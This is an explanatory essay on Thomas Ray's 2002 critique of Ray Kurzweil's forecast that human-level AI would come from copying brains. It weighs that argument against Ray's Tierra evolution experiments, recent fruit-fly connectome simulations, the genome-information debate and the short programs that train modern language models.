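# Thomas Ray's "Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy" and the forecast that AI would come from copying the brain

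## Kurzweil's forecast, Thomas Ray and the book that brought them together

*Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy* is a chapter that the American biologist Thomas Ray wrote for *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, a 2002 collection about the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level artificial intelligence. The fallacy in the title is an assumption Thomas Ray found in that forecast, that people will make intelligent machines by copying human brains and that the machines will at first be human in form. He argued that nobody can copy a brain into the materials of a computer, that speed alone does not make a computer intelligent, and that any intelligence native to computers would be unlike ours. He did not know whether such an intelligence would ever appear.

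### The forecast

Kurzweil was already known for a machine that reads print aloud, a music synthesizer and speech-recognition software. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that machines would match human intelligence within a few decades and then surpass it. His argument starts with hardware and Moore's law, the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Smaller transistors also switch faster, because electrons have less distance to cross. Kurzweil was most interested in chips for neural networks, programs made of many simple linked units loosely modelled on nerve cells. On such chips, twice as many processors, each running twice as fast, give four times the computing power in two years, or a doubling every year.

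To find out when that curve would reach the brain, he needed a figure for the brain. Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, took 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, and let every connection perform 200 calculations per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

He thought this was on the high side, and noted that other estimates were ten to a thousand times lower. In 1997, by his account, $2,000 bought neural-network chips capable of about 2 × 10⁹ such calculations per second. Twenty-three yearly doublings multiply that by roughly 8.4 million, which gives 1.7 × 10¹⁶ in 2020. This calculation is one doubling short, because it starts with $2,000 of chips and ends with a $1,000 computer, but Kurzweil allowed that he might be off by "a year or two".

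Ray's chapter reduces this forecast to a single date, about 2020, when individual machines would equal the brain in computations per second. Kurzweil gave several dates, depending on the machine. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, $1,000 computers that spent most of their time on neural-network calculations in 2020, and ordinary personal computers in 2025. He put the brain's memory at a million billion bits and expected that much computer memory to cost $1,000 by 2023. By 2029, he predicted, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a thousand brains.

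Moore's law alone could not sustain the growth in computing power that Kurzweil forecast. He expected Moore's law to run out by 2020, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms thick, and another technology to take over, perhaps chips stacked in three dimensions, computing with light, or circuits of carbon nanotubes. He was confident because of what he called the Law of Accelerating Returns, under which any evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up exponentially. A critical review in The New York Review of Books pointed out that Kurzweil had invented this law himself.

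Kurzweil wrote in the prologue that matching the brain's capacity would not automatically give a computer the flexibility of human intelligence, because the computer's organization and content, its software, mattered equally. His main proposal was to get that software from the brain itself. One could freeze the brain of someone who had just died, image it in slices thin enough to show every connection, and assemble the images into a three-dimensional map. Later, better magnetic resonance scanners would map living brains without harm. In the forecasts that The Christian Science Monitor collected from him in *'Human' machines*, the entire brain would be scanned between 2020 and 2025.

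Kurzweil saw two uses for the scans, and much of the later quarrel depends on the difference between them. The first was brain reverse engineering, in which engineers could study a region until they understood how it worked, then build networks that worked in a similar way but left out whatever a machine did not need. Kurzweil's example was a vision chip from the company Synaptics that imitated the early stages of sight in mammals. The second was brain copying, in which they could reproduce a particular person's brain, including its memories, connection by connection, without fully understanding how the whole was organized. Kurzweil called this harder "but also ultimately feasible".

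Kurzweil also described a route in the book that needs no scanner. He thought that people could train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language, and then have them read the world's books, magazines and journals. He expected computers to be reading with understanding by the 2010s. But the book gives this route far less space than the scans, and when Kurzweil defended the forecast three years later in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he talked about the brain instead. He remarked that few people still doubted the hardware, that some still doubted the software, and that a project to reverse engineer the brain, comparable to the Human Genome Project, was under way.

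The final milestone in Kurzweil's forecast is the Turing test. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange typed messages with a human and a machine. If the judge could not tell which was which, he argued, we should grant that the machine was thinking. In Kurzweil's chapter set in 2019, a fictional judge still identifies the computer after about twenty minutes. In the chapter set in 2029, computers routinely pass seemingly valid forms of the test, though people still argue about whether machine intelligence equals human intelligence in all its variety. Scientists in that chapter have worked out fewer than half of the brain's specialized regions, so even on Kurzweil's timetable the first machines to pass would not be complete copies of a human brain.

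All of this was a long way off when Ray's chapter came out. Kurzweil was entering a program in a Turing test competition at the time. In ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online discussion of the collection, he said that no machine was yet close to passing.

### An ecologist and his programs

Ray studied the rainforest before he worked with computers. The early entries in his publication list, *Welcome to Tom Ray's publications*, are mostly about tropical climbing plants. In the first, a 1975 paper in *Science*, he and Donald Strong described how a vine seedling finds a tree to climb by growing towards darkness. His Harvard doctorate was on another vine, and he also published a note in *Science* on butterflies that follow army ants to feed on the droppings of birds that follow the ants. He taught at the University of Delaware from 1981, spent much of the 1990s at ATR, a research institute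 near Kyoto, and moved to the University of Oklahoma in 1998.

From about 1990, Ray's publications cover Tierra as well as vines. Tierra, the system that made him known outside botany, is a simulated computer in which programs evolve, and it has its own simple instruction set. Ray described the first results in a 1991 paper, "An approach to the synthesis of life".

He began by writing a single 80-instruction program by hand that did nothing but copy itself. It finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves that much free memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and then releases the copy as a separate program. The copy does the same. Tierra repeatedly gives each program a short turn on the processor, so they all run side by side.

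Tierra deliberately introduces errors by occasionally flipping a random bit, either in a program in memory or in an instruction being copied. Most of these mutations do nothing or ruin the program. A few let it reproduce in a slightly different way, and its descendants inherit the change.

Memory is limited, and the programs soon fill it. A routine that Ray called the reaper then starts removing them, generally the oldest first, though programs that keep making errors move up the queue. Tierra does not score the programs or compare them with a target, whereas in most attempts to use evolution in computing, an engineer decides in advance what counts as good and breeds for it. A type of program becomes common in Tierra only by leaving more copies before the reaper reaches it.

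Shorter programs take less time to copy, so they can leave more copies, and Ray found that the programs shrank. He also found some, only 45 instructions long, that seemed too short to work because they had lost the part that does the copying. These were parasites that used their neighbours' copying routines. To jump to another piece of code, a program in Tierra searches nearby memory for a matching pattern of instructions instead of going to a numbered address. A program without a copying routine can therefore find one in a neighbour and run it to produce another parasite. This doesn't harm the neighbour's code, but the parasites compete with their hosts for space. They also need those hosts to reproduce, so when parasites become too common and hosts grow scarce, the number of parasites falls.

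Hosts then evolved resistance to particular parasites, and new parasites evolved that got round it. Some full-length programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite's code redirected the parasite's processor time into copying the hyper-parasite. The shortest program to evolve that could still reproduce unaided had 22 instructions, a little over a quarter of the length of the program Ray had written.

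Ray had written only the ancestor and the rules. The parasites and the defences evolved, and they depended on details of the simulated machine, such as the search for matching patterns, that he had included for other reasons. That experience explains much of the chapter. He had watched evolution find uses for a computer that he, its designer, had not thought of, so he was likely to be impatient with a plan to fill computers with copies of something we already have. The experience also explains his alternative, a reserve across the internet where digital organisms could evolve undisturbed.

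### How the chapter came about

Ray wrote "forget the Turing test" years before he argued with Kurzweil. The phrase ends a passage in his 1994 paper, "An evolutionary approach to synthetic biology: Zen and the art of creating life", one section of which Ray (1995) also put online as *Natural Evolution in an Artificial Medium*. In that passage, he wrote that if evolution inside computers ever led to intelligent beings, they would probably be so alien that we would have trouble recognizing them. People hardly notice that plants sense things, even though plants are related to us.

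By 1996 the phrase had become a heading, *Forget the Turing Test*. There Ray granted that the test's defenders treat it as a sufficient sign of intelligence but not a necessary one, so a machine could fail it and still be intelligent. He objected to it anyway, as a red herring that drew both debate and research towards imitating people. In *The Burden of Preconception*, Ray (1996) made the comparison with early cinema. He complained that designers of virtual worlds kept reproducing streets, shops and doors in a new medium, much as the first film-makers had used the camera to film stage plays.

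Kurzweil's part in the story begins in September 1998 at the Telecosm conference at Lake Tahoe, which the technology writer George Gilder ran with *Forbes*. A panel there discussed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* some months before it was published. Ray gave the panel a lecture that expanded on remarks he had made a few days earlier at a meeting on digital life in Cambridge, England. The slides that Ray (1999) later posted as *Beyond the Turing Test* match the central part of the chapter almost item by item: early cinema, the virtual Tower Records store, the online community Alpha World, the thought experiment about robots who have never met carbon-based life, and the nature reserve for programs.

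Ray had therefore decided by 1994, before the book he criticizes was published, that machine intelligence would not resemble ours. Kurzweil's scanned brains then gave him the clearest example yet of the mistake he had been describing. This helps explain why the chapter can read like two essays joined together, one on what computers are good for as a medium and one on Kurzweil, though it doesn't weaken the argument. Moore's law and the copying of a brain don't appear in any of the slide titles. Ray's arguments about them respond directly to the book, and he either added them later or covered them under the one slide headed "Artificial Intelligence".

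Discovery Institute Press published the collection in June 2002, though Ray's list of publications gives the publisher as Viking, which had published Kurzweil's book. The other critics were the philosopher John Searle, the biologist Michael Denton and the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski. Gilder and the volume's editor, Jay Richards, wrote the introduction. Ray was an unusual contributor, since the Discovery Institute is best known for promoting intelligent design and he was proposing to produce minds through unguided evolution. Kurzweil wrote replies to his critics for the same volume. When ISCID brought contributors together online that July, Ray sent written comments and his apologies, because he would be asleep in Kyoto at the time.

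The chapter opens with two complaints about Kurzweil's basic science. Kurzweil had written that a quantum computer's printed answer remains undetermined until a conscious being looks at the page. Ray objected that measurement settles a quantum outcome and that the printer can do the measuring with nobody watching, as most physicists would agree. Ray also complained that Kurzweil used "chaos" inconsistently, treating growing diversity as order when species evolve and as disorder when an embryo develops. Kurzweil's own book answers these complaints only weakly. He offered one of the disputed quantum passages as just "one perspective", but stated the same view flatly elsewhere, and he let "chaos" mean different things for different processes, which is roughly what Ray objected to. Ray thought these errors damaged Kurzweil's credibility, but neither his main argument nor Kurzweil's forecast depends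 on them. Kurzweil noted that none of his projections relied on quantum computing, and he had drawn the hardware curve from the measured speed and price of machines.

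## Can a brain be copied into a computer?

The Turing Fallacy combines a claim about method, that intelligent machines will come from copied brains, with a claim about the result, that they will at first be human in form. Either claim could be true without the other, since a machine made in some other way could still be humanlike, and one built on principles taken from the brain could be very strange. Ray rejected both claims and argued that copying a brain into a computer is impossible.

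### The argument against copying

Ray quotes Kurzweil's description of brain copying from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. A scan would record the cell bodies, the fibres that link them, and the vesicles, which are tiny packets of neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals from one neuron to the next). Engineers would then need only to copy all this into a large enough neural computer, "connection by connection, synapse by synapse, neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter".

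"How do we copy a serotonin molecule or a presynaptic vesicle into silicon?" Ray asked. His case against the proposal has five steps:

1. Nobody has a technology for building such complicated microscopic structure on the scale of a brain, so even a complete map would not let anyone build the copy.
2. A replica in metal and silicon would not work as a brain anyway, because its parts would have different physical, chemical and electrical properties from the originals.
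3. To get a working version, engineers would have to abstract the function of each part of the brain and then find something in the new medium that performs it. That would take a deep understanding of the brain, and many devices that nobody has yet invented.
4. They could not simplify the job by leaving out whatever merely holds the brain together or keeps it alive, because those parts handle information too.
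5. Intelligent processing in a computer must therefore use fundamentally different structures and processes, and neither brain copying nor brain reverse engineering can produce it.

In the fourth step, Ray gave two counterexamples to Kurzweil's remark that much of a neuron's elaborate structure only supports the cell itself. Blood keeps the brain alive, but it also delivers hormones, which are part of the brain's chemical signalling. A neuron's electrical signal travels along the same membrane that holds the cell together. Ray did allow that a copy in the same carbon chemistry might work, if someone could start it up and give it a body.

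Ray treats "very hard" as if it meant "impossible". If engineers could build a working version by understanding the brain deeply enough, then reverse engineering is possible in principle, however long it takes. To rule it out, Ray has to rely on the difference in materials between brains and computers.

### A replica or a simulation?

The difficulty of building a metal brain matters only if Kurzweil wanted to build one. Ray acknowledged that the quoted passage is ambiguous and could describe a software simulation, but from the context he took Kurzweil to be proposing actual silicon neurons, vesicles and neurotransmitters, wired together.

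Kurzweil's other writing from those years suggests otherwise. Kurzweil (2000) described re-creating the brain's processes in a neural computer, and expected that a copy of his own brain made in 2035 would, after some adjustment, act as if it were him. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a 2001 response to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he wrote that computers had already emulated single neurons and even substantial clusters of them in detail, which is a claim about software. Still, a biologist could reasonably take his phrase "neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter" literally.

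A software model of the brain has to store numbers that represent the properties of brain tissue and update them by the right rules. Serotonin, for example, would be represented by a concentration and a rule for how that concentration affects a cell. The chip doesn't need to have the same properties as the tissue, and the model requires no technology for building microscopic structure. Ray's own Tierra worked this way. Its search for matching patterns existed only in software, with no counterpart in the physical processor.

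Ray seems to have seen the possibility of simulation. Later in the chapter he complains about forcing the digital medium to simulate our physics, chemistry and biology. His objection is that this wastes the medium, not that it is impossible. So the only part of his argument that still applies to a simulation is that somebody has to find out which properties of the tissue matter and what rules they follow.

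### Do different materials need different processes?

Ray also applied his conclusion to reverse engineering, where it depends on the claim that a different material requires a different process. This is obviously true in the sense that ions crossing a membrane are physically different from electrons moving through a transistor. But the two can still turn the same inputs into the same outputs by the same intermediate steps.

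One of Kurzweil's examples is the "silicon retina", a chip developed by the engineer Carver Mead. A grid of resistors averages the light falling around each point, as a layer of cells does in the eye, and the chip signals how far each point differs from that average. Because the chip is a physical device, it answers Ray's argument even on Ray's own reading of Kurzweil. In ISCID's 2002 online discussion, Kurzweil also pointed to cochlear implants, which take over from damaged cells in the inner ear and stimulate the hearing nerve directly. He added that nothing inherent in biological systems prevents nonbiological ones from emulating them.

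Both examples, the retina and the inner ear, come from the edge of the brain, where researchers can control the input and know roughly what the output is for. The same isn't true of the circuits that store a memory of a conversation. But the examples do refute the general rule that a change of material forces a change of process.

Ray also wrote that a metallic system could never "precisely and exactly" copy the function of a brain. That is probably right, but how much it matters depends on how much error a brain can tolerate. Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, a blog post by someone far less optimistic than Kurzweil about the timing, argues that the brain is a robust signal-processing system and that an emulation should work with far less detail than quantum chemistry. The difference in materials is a good reason to expect that copying a brain would use a computer inefficiently, but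 not to think it is impossible.

### Kurzweil's reply

In his reply to Ray, "What Turing Fallacy?", Kurzweil described mathematics as the intermediate language between brain and machine. Researchers work out equations for what a neuron or a region does, and a computer can then run those equations as precisely as the job requires. Kurzweil said that researchers need to model only the salient functions, and he replied that hormones carry little information. Ray had presented abstraction and translation as an obstacle, but Kurzweil said they were the process he was proposing.

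Besides Mead's retina, Kurzweil cited Lloyd Watts's computer models of the brain regions that process sound. He expected researchers to finish modeling the whole brain within thirty years, by the early 2030s. He also denied presenting copying as the only route to machine intelligence. Ray had already partly conceded this, writing that Kurzweil would probably be content with any route that achieved it.

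Kurzweil is right about translation for reverse engineering, but the passage Ray quoted was about copying the brain, which appealed because it would let engineers skip much of the understanding. Ray noticed that Kurzweil was "ambivalent on this critical point", since he writes in the same book both that we need only copy the brain and that, to do it right, we need to know its salient mechanisms. The most coherent version of his position is in the 2000 lecture, where copying requires understanding the local processes but not how the whole works. Later, in a reply to the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that Overcoming Bias quotes, Kurzweil denied ever having proposed to simulate a brain "bottom up" without understanding its information processing. By then he was much closer to Ray about what the work requires, though not about how long it would take.

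The reply about hormones is incomplete. A hormone spreads widely through the blood, so a model could store its level as a single, slowly changing number. But its effect on each neuron depends on that neuron's receptors, which differ between cell types, so the responses may not be simple.

Kurzweil did think some chemistry mattered. In a 2002 email exchange about preserving brains by freezing, reproduced in Darwin's *Ray Kurzweil on Memory and Cryonics*, he worried most about neurotransmitter concentrations, which he considered critical to how the brain learns. So both men thought a good copy must include some chemistry, but they disagreed about how much and about whether anyone could put it into equations. There was little evidence either way in 2002, but there is more now, most of it from fruit flies.

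### What a fly's wiring can do

A connectome is a wiring diagram of a nervous system that shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses. Researchers make one by slicing the tissue very thinly, photographing the slices with an electron microscope, tracing each neuron with software and correcting the errors by hand. In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. In September 2026 another collaboration finished mapping a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far, as Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced. Running a network of this size is no longer difficult, and *FPGAFly* (2026) describes running a 166,700-neuron fly connectome on a single chip.

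The map does not show how the neurons behave. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists what is missing, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. Philip Shiu and colleagues nevertheless built a simple model of the female brain in 2024. They gave every neuron identical properties, set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and adjusted one overall constant by trial and error. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions.

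Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, extended this to a female fly's brain and nerve cord together, a network of 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. They kept Shiu's settings and trained nothing. Each neuron follows one main equation:

τ dv/dt = (v₀ − v) + g

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, v₀ its resting value of −52 millivolts, g the input from other neurons, and τ a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Without input, the voltage drifts back to rest. If it rises above −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets, and its signal raises or lowers g in the neurons it connects to, by an amount proportional to the number of synapses. In the animal, the membrane, which Ray used as an example, both holds the cell together and carries the signal. The equation approximates the signal and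 leaves out the rest, a separation Ray said nobody could make.

The team put the network into a simulated body and tested it in nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour. The simulated flies reached 95% of them. When the team shuffled which neurons connect to which, while keeping each neuron's number of connections and whether they excite or inhibit, the figure fell to 18%. When they switched off the senses and replayed the leg commands from successful runs, starting at a slightly different angle, it fell to 2%. Ray had asked what would become of a copied brain without a body and its senses. In these tests, the copy needed constant feedback through a body, as well as the particular wiring, to find most of the odours.

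The 95% needs a caveat because the network does only part of the steering. It supplies the fly's attraction or aversion to the smell, plus the drive to the legs. Two hand-written rules connect the network to the body, and one of them calculates the direction of the turn from the difference in odour between left and right.

Its tolerance for damage also bears on Ray's demand for exactness. In a smaller arena with three sources, the flies still reached an average of 2.5 after the team removed a random 20% of the neurons. Removing the 1% with the most synapses stopped them altogether. A rough copy may be good enough, as long as the errors don't affect the most connected neurons.

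### Where the chemistry goes missing

The model produced too much activity in a centre for smell memory. An odour activated 68% of the cells there, compared with between 5 and 10% in the real fly, and the cells kept firing after the odour had gone. To bring the number into the natural range, the team had to reduce one class of synapse to 15% of its assumed strength. One neuron that normally quiets this centre had the opposite effect, because the software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the images had misidentified it. Correcting that neuron alone did not fix the excess activity.

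The connectome also does not record direct electrical junctions between neurons. In the simulation, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape take-off failed to activate its motor neuron because the two communicate partly through these junctions. The pathway worked once the researchers added a link by hand.

The basic model has no neuromodulation, the kind of signalling Ray stressed, in which chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin change how whole circuits behave. To study learning, Minnick and colleagues added a rule that stands in for dopamine and weakens certain synapses when a fly meets an odour together with a punishment signal. All 20 simulated flies reached the odour before training, and none did afterwards. But the punishment signal alone had almost the same effect. When the team used the version with the weakened synapses, the flies learned to avoid the odour only if it had come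 with the punishment.

Kurzweil and Ray could both cite this experiment as support. A rule in a computer stood in for dopamine and produced roughly the right behaviour, as Kurzweil said it would. But the rule came from years of experiments on what dopamine does in flies, and nobody could have worked it out from the wiring. This is the abstraction and translation Ray described, done for one chemical and one class of synapse.

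Other groups get more lifelike behaviour by training a model to make up for what the connectome lacks. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reported that researchers at a neuroscience conference in November 2026 presented a digital fly with each of its 96 leg muscles linked to the motor neurons that contract it. When they prompted it to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity similar to that of living flies. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) goes further and uses the connectome as the architecture of a trained controller.

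Training makes such results hard to interpret. Minnick and colleagues mention an experiment in which a worm's connectome, read through a trained decoder, made a simulated fly's body walk like a fly, although the worm's wiring does not contain the fly's way of walking. Mineault made the same complaint about a popular video of a fly connectome playing the video game Beat Saber, because the system had been overtrained on one music track and made little use of its visual input.

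Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes down to some chosen level of detail. The untrained fly is a crude attempt at emulation. None of the models they reviewed scored highly on every measure, and most left out neuromodulation. They list hormones among the things that might prove necessary, but regard the question as strictly empirical. That seems a better position than Ray's certainty that the chemistry rules out a copy, or Kurzweil's confidence that hormones hardly matter.

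### Mice and people

The human brain has roughly half a million times as many neurons as the fly model, and researchers have mapped only tiny pieces of mammalian brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the animal's brain, containing some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The map records structure but, like other maps made by electron microscopy, contains very little about which receptors and other molecules the cells carry. Anyone who wants to simulate the tissue has to find or infer much of what is missing.

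The largest comparable piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully proofread neurons among the roughly 16,000 identified in it. On Kurzweil's timetable, a scan of the whole brain should exist by now.

Cost was one obstacle. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Better software has since cut the cost of proofreading sharply, and Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that it is about the same as the cost of imaging. Storage is another obstacle, since images of a whole human brain would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

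Recording a brain in action is harder still, because the animal has to stay alive. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, even in a worm with a few hundred. Early spending on simulation did not make up for the missing data. The Blue Brain Project began work on a digital rodent brain in 2005, and the European Union's Human Brain Project began pursuing related goals in 2013, with about €1 billion over a decade. According to the online guide to the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025), several of Blue Brain's original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

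Researchers in the field have not concluded that Ray was right that copying a brain into a computer is impossible. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as something that will eventually happen, though probably not for a few decades, which would be well after Kurzweil's forecast of the early 2030s. Kurzweil's emphasis on scanning has already failed as a forecast of how AI would be built, because the leading AI systems of 2026 did not come from scanned brains.

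### Ray's "mental organs"

Ray (2011) later proposed, in *Future Minds, Mental Organs, and Ways of Knowing*, that the mind contains dozens of "mental organs", perhaps more than a hundred. A mental organ is the population of neurons that carry a particular kind of receptor, or a group of closely related receptors, for chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine. The neurons need not be next to each other, and one neuron may belong to several organs. Ray assigned logic, reason and language to the neurons with serotonin-1 receptors, and compassion and forgiveness to those with imidazoline receptors.

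He called this a hypothesis that still needed rigorous experimental confirmation, and he referred readers to an unpublished manuscript for his methods. Parts of the essay are more speculative. Ray suggests that Socrates had an exceptional "bloom" of the serotonin-1 organ and the Buddha one of serotonin-7, and it is hard to see how anyone could check this.

The essay ends with advice to "mental engineers", among whom Ray includes people who want to create artificial intelligence, emulate human minds or download them into something else. He warns that they usually concentrate on reasoning and language, which on his account involve only a few of the mental organs, so they would leave out most of what makes us human. He finds the mind's structure more encouraging. The brain, he writes, contains "dedicated wetware for each mental function", so engineers could learn what kinds of circuits produce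 each kind of feeling, and perhaps consciousness too.

This is a considerable change from 2002, when Ray held that intelligent processing in computers "can not be copied from organic brains". He no longer argues that the materials rule the project out. He tells engineers to understand the brain first and then describes what they might find. This is similar to Kurzweil's plan to reverse engineer the brain, except that Ray focuses on receptors instead of regions. But he doesn't say that the circuits would work in silicon, and he admits that his research offers no guidance on how to make a mind emerge from an artificial system.

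"Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy" concedes less about brain copying and, if anything, implies that the task is bigger. If mental organs exist, a connectome made by electron microscopy would miss them, because the images show little about which receptors a neuron carries. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, may do better. It swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, and it preserves labels on chosen proteins, so researchers could in principle map the receptors along with the wiring.

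## Does enough computing power bring intelligence?

Kurzweil could be wrong about scanning brains and still right that machines would match us. Ray therefore needed a separate argument about the outcome. He began with three things that he thought people confuse. A machine might have:

1. computing power equal to the level of human intelligence, meaning as many operations per second as a brain;
2. computing performance equal to that level, meaning that it does intelligent things as well as people do;
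3. computing like human intelligence, meaning that it thinks the way people think.

A supercomputer that forecasts the weather may have as much computing power as a brain and still be unable to hold a conversation. Kurzweil draws a conclusion about what machines will be able to do from curves that mostly show computing power, and Ray thought this step made the forecast uncertain.

### The case against certainty

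Ray accepted that human-level computing power would probably arrive "someday". But he argued that this power would be useless until somebody organized it, which he called a software problem. He thought Moore's law wouldn't help solve it, because the law doesn't make even chip designs exponentially more complex, so there is no reason to expect software complexity to grow that fast.

He also thought engineers were close to their limits. Satellites, space telescopes, shuttles, planetary probes, the Pentium chip and operating systems all had what he called "alarming failure rates". The largest programs had tens of millions of lines of code, and he doubted that people could produce and manage hundreds of millions or billions. He concluded that there was "no evidence" that we would ever be able to design and build intelligent software.

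This is less of a prediction than it sounds. Ray gave no rival date, and his target was Kurzweil's confidence.

The argument about lines of code also assumes that intelligent software would be enormously long and that people would have to write it. Ray defended neither assumption, and the second is surprising from someone who had watched Tierra produce working parasites that nobody wrote. But he limited his claim to "conventional approaches" and hoped that evolution might do better, so the fairest reading is that engineers probably can't write an intelligent program by hand. The Cyc project is decent evidence for that. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give a computer common sense by typing in facts and rules. It accumulated tens of millions of them over the following decades but never became generally intelligent.

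### Do complex systems fail too often?

Kurzweil replied to Ray in the 2002 collection and again, by name, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), under the heading "The Criticism from Failure Rates". Alan reposted much of the chapter containing that section in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*. Kurzweil asked which alarming failure rates Ray had in mind. He wrote that computers routinely land airliners and monitor patients in intensive care, and almost never malfunction. He said the Pentium's problems were subtle, had almost no repercussions and were soon fixed.

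Kurzweil took the Pentium's flaw too lightly. The 1994 flaw made the chip give slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, and it cost Intel $475 million. But Ray listed failures without giving failure rates, and such a list can grow simply because there are more machines.

Ray's guess about large programs has not held up well either. Two Google engineers, Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg, reported in 2016 that the company kept about two billion lines of code in a single repository. The repository held many separate programs, so it doesn't show that anyone could manage a single program of that length. Still, thousands of engineers changed that code every day, and Google's services kept running.

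Kurzweil's better point was that imperfection is part of any complex process, including human intelligence. A space probe may be lost because of one bad instruction, but people usually carry on after a mistake, as do today's AI models, which are useful despite making many. Ray's examples were mostly of systems like the probe, where a small error can ruin everything, and there was no particular reason to expect intelligence to be like that.

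### How much information does it take to specify a brain?

On the length of the software, Kurzweil answered that nature specifies a brain with far less than billions of lines of code. His calculation starts from the human genome, which has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, so it holds two bits, which makes 6 billion bits in all. Kurzweil estimated that only about 3% of this was unique:

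6 × 10⁹ bits × 0.03 ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 2.3 × 10⁷ bytes.

That is about 23 million bytes, small enough for a commercial program of the time. Kurzweil later changed the inputs, though any of his figures would serve his argument. In 2005 he put the compressed genome at 30 to 100 million bytes, with perhaps two thirds describing how the brain works. By 2010 he was using 50 million bytes, half of them for the brain, which he equated to a million lines of code.

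Kurzweil argued that so little information can produce a brain because most of it describes patterns that repeat. The cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons, but a small number of genes describe its basic module of four cell types and, in effect, specify billions of copies with some random variation. He thought that the brain gains the rest of its information through contact with the world, and that a mature brain holds thousands of trillions of bytes, at least a hundred million times as much as the design.

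The biologist PZ Myers attacked this argument in 2010, after Kurzweil used it in a talk. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he objected that the genome "is not the program; it's the data". He argued that the program is the whole process of development, in which cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. Nobody can work out from those bytes what RHEB does, because that depends on the other proteins it acts on, which biologists had to discover by experiment.

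Kurzweil replied that he had offered the genome as a measure of complexity, not as a recipe for building a brain. Myers (2010) still disagreed, arguing in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that measuring the information in a seed doesn't set an upper limit on the complexity of what grows from it, just as counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't tell you how much information is in the games that run on it. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) read Kurzweil more generously, as separating the brain's design from the memories in it, but added that the design itself depends on interaction with the environment.

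Information theory has a precise version of this complaint. The length of the shortest program that produces some result depends on the machine that runs it. If K(x) is that length, then for two machines A and B

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c is the length of a program that makes A behave like B. For the genome, B is a living cell inside a developing body, and A is a computer. Kurzweil counted K_B and left out c, the code needed to imitate the cell. One could perhaps keep c short by writing down only the laws of physics, but then running the program would take an absurd amount of computing power.

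Another gap matters more for the dispute with Ray, because a program can be short and still be almost impossible to find. Twenty-three million bytes can be arranged in 2 to the power of 184 million ways, and evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to ours. Kurzweil's calculation is a good answer to the claim that intelligent software must be unmanageably long, but it does much less to answer Ray's doubt that people will ever come up with it.

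### Short programs that learn

People write a fairly short program that builds a large neural network and trains it, and the training finds most of what they would otherwise have had to come up with themselves. The network starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections. It reads a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. The program then calculates the loss, which is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the network gave to what came next. The better the predictions, the lower the loss. The program uses calculus to find which way to adjust each parameter to lower the loss a little, and repeats this over trillions of words.

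*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this loss as a measure of how well a network can compress the information in text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good results and teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

The code for the first stage can be short. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published nanoGPT, which uses about 300 lines to define the network and another 300 to train it. It reproduces the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-2 family, which has 124 million parameters. The code relies on large software libraries, and a frontier company needs far more code to use thousands of chips efficiently. But nobody writes the parameters, which hold most of what the model has learned. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters.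 At one byte each, that is over 40,000 times Kurzweil's figure for the genome.

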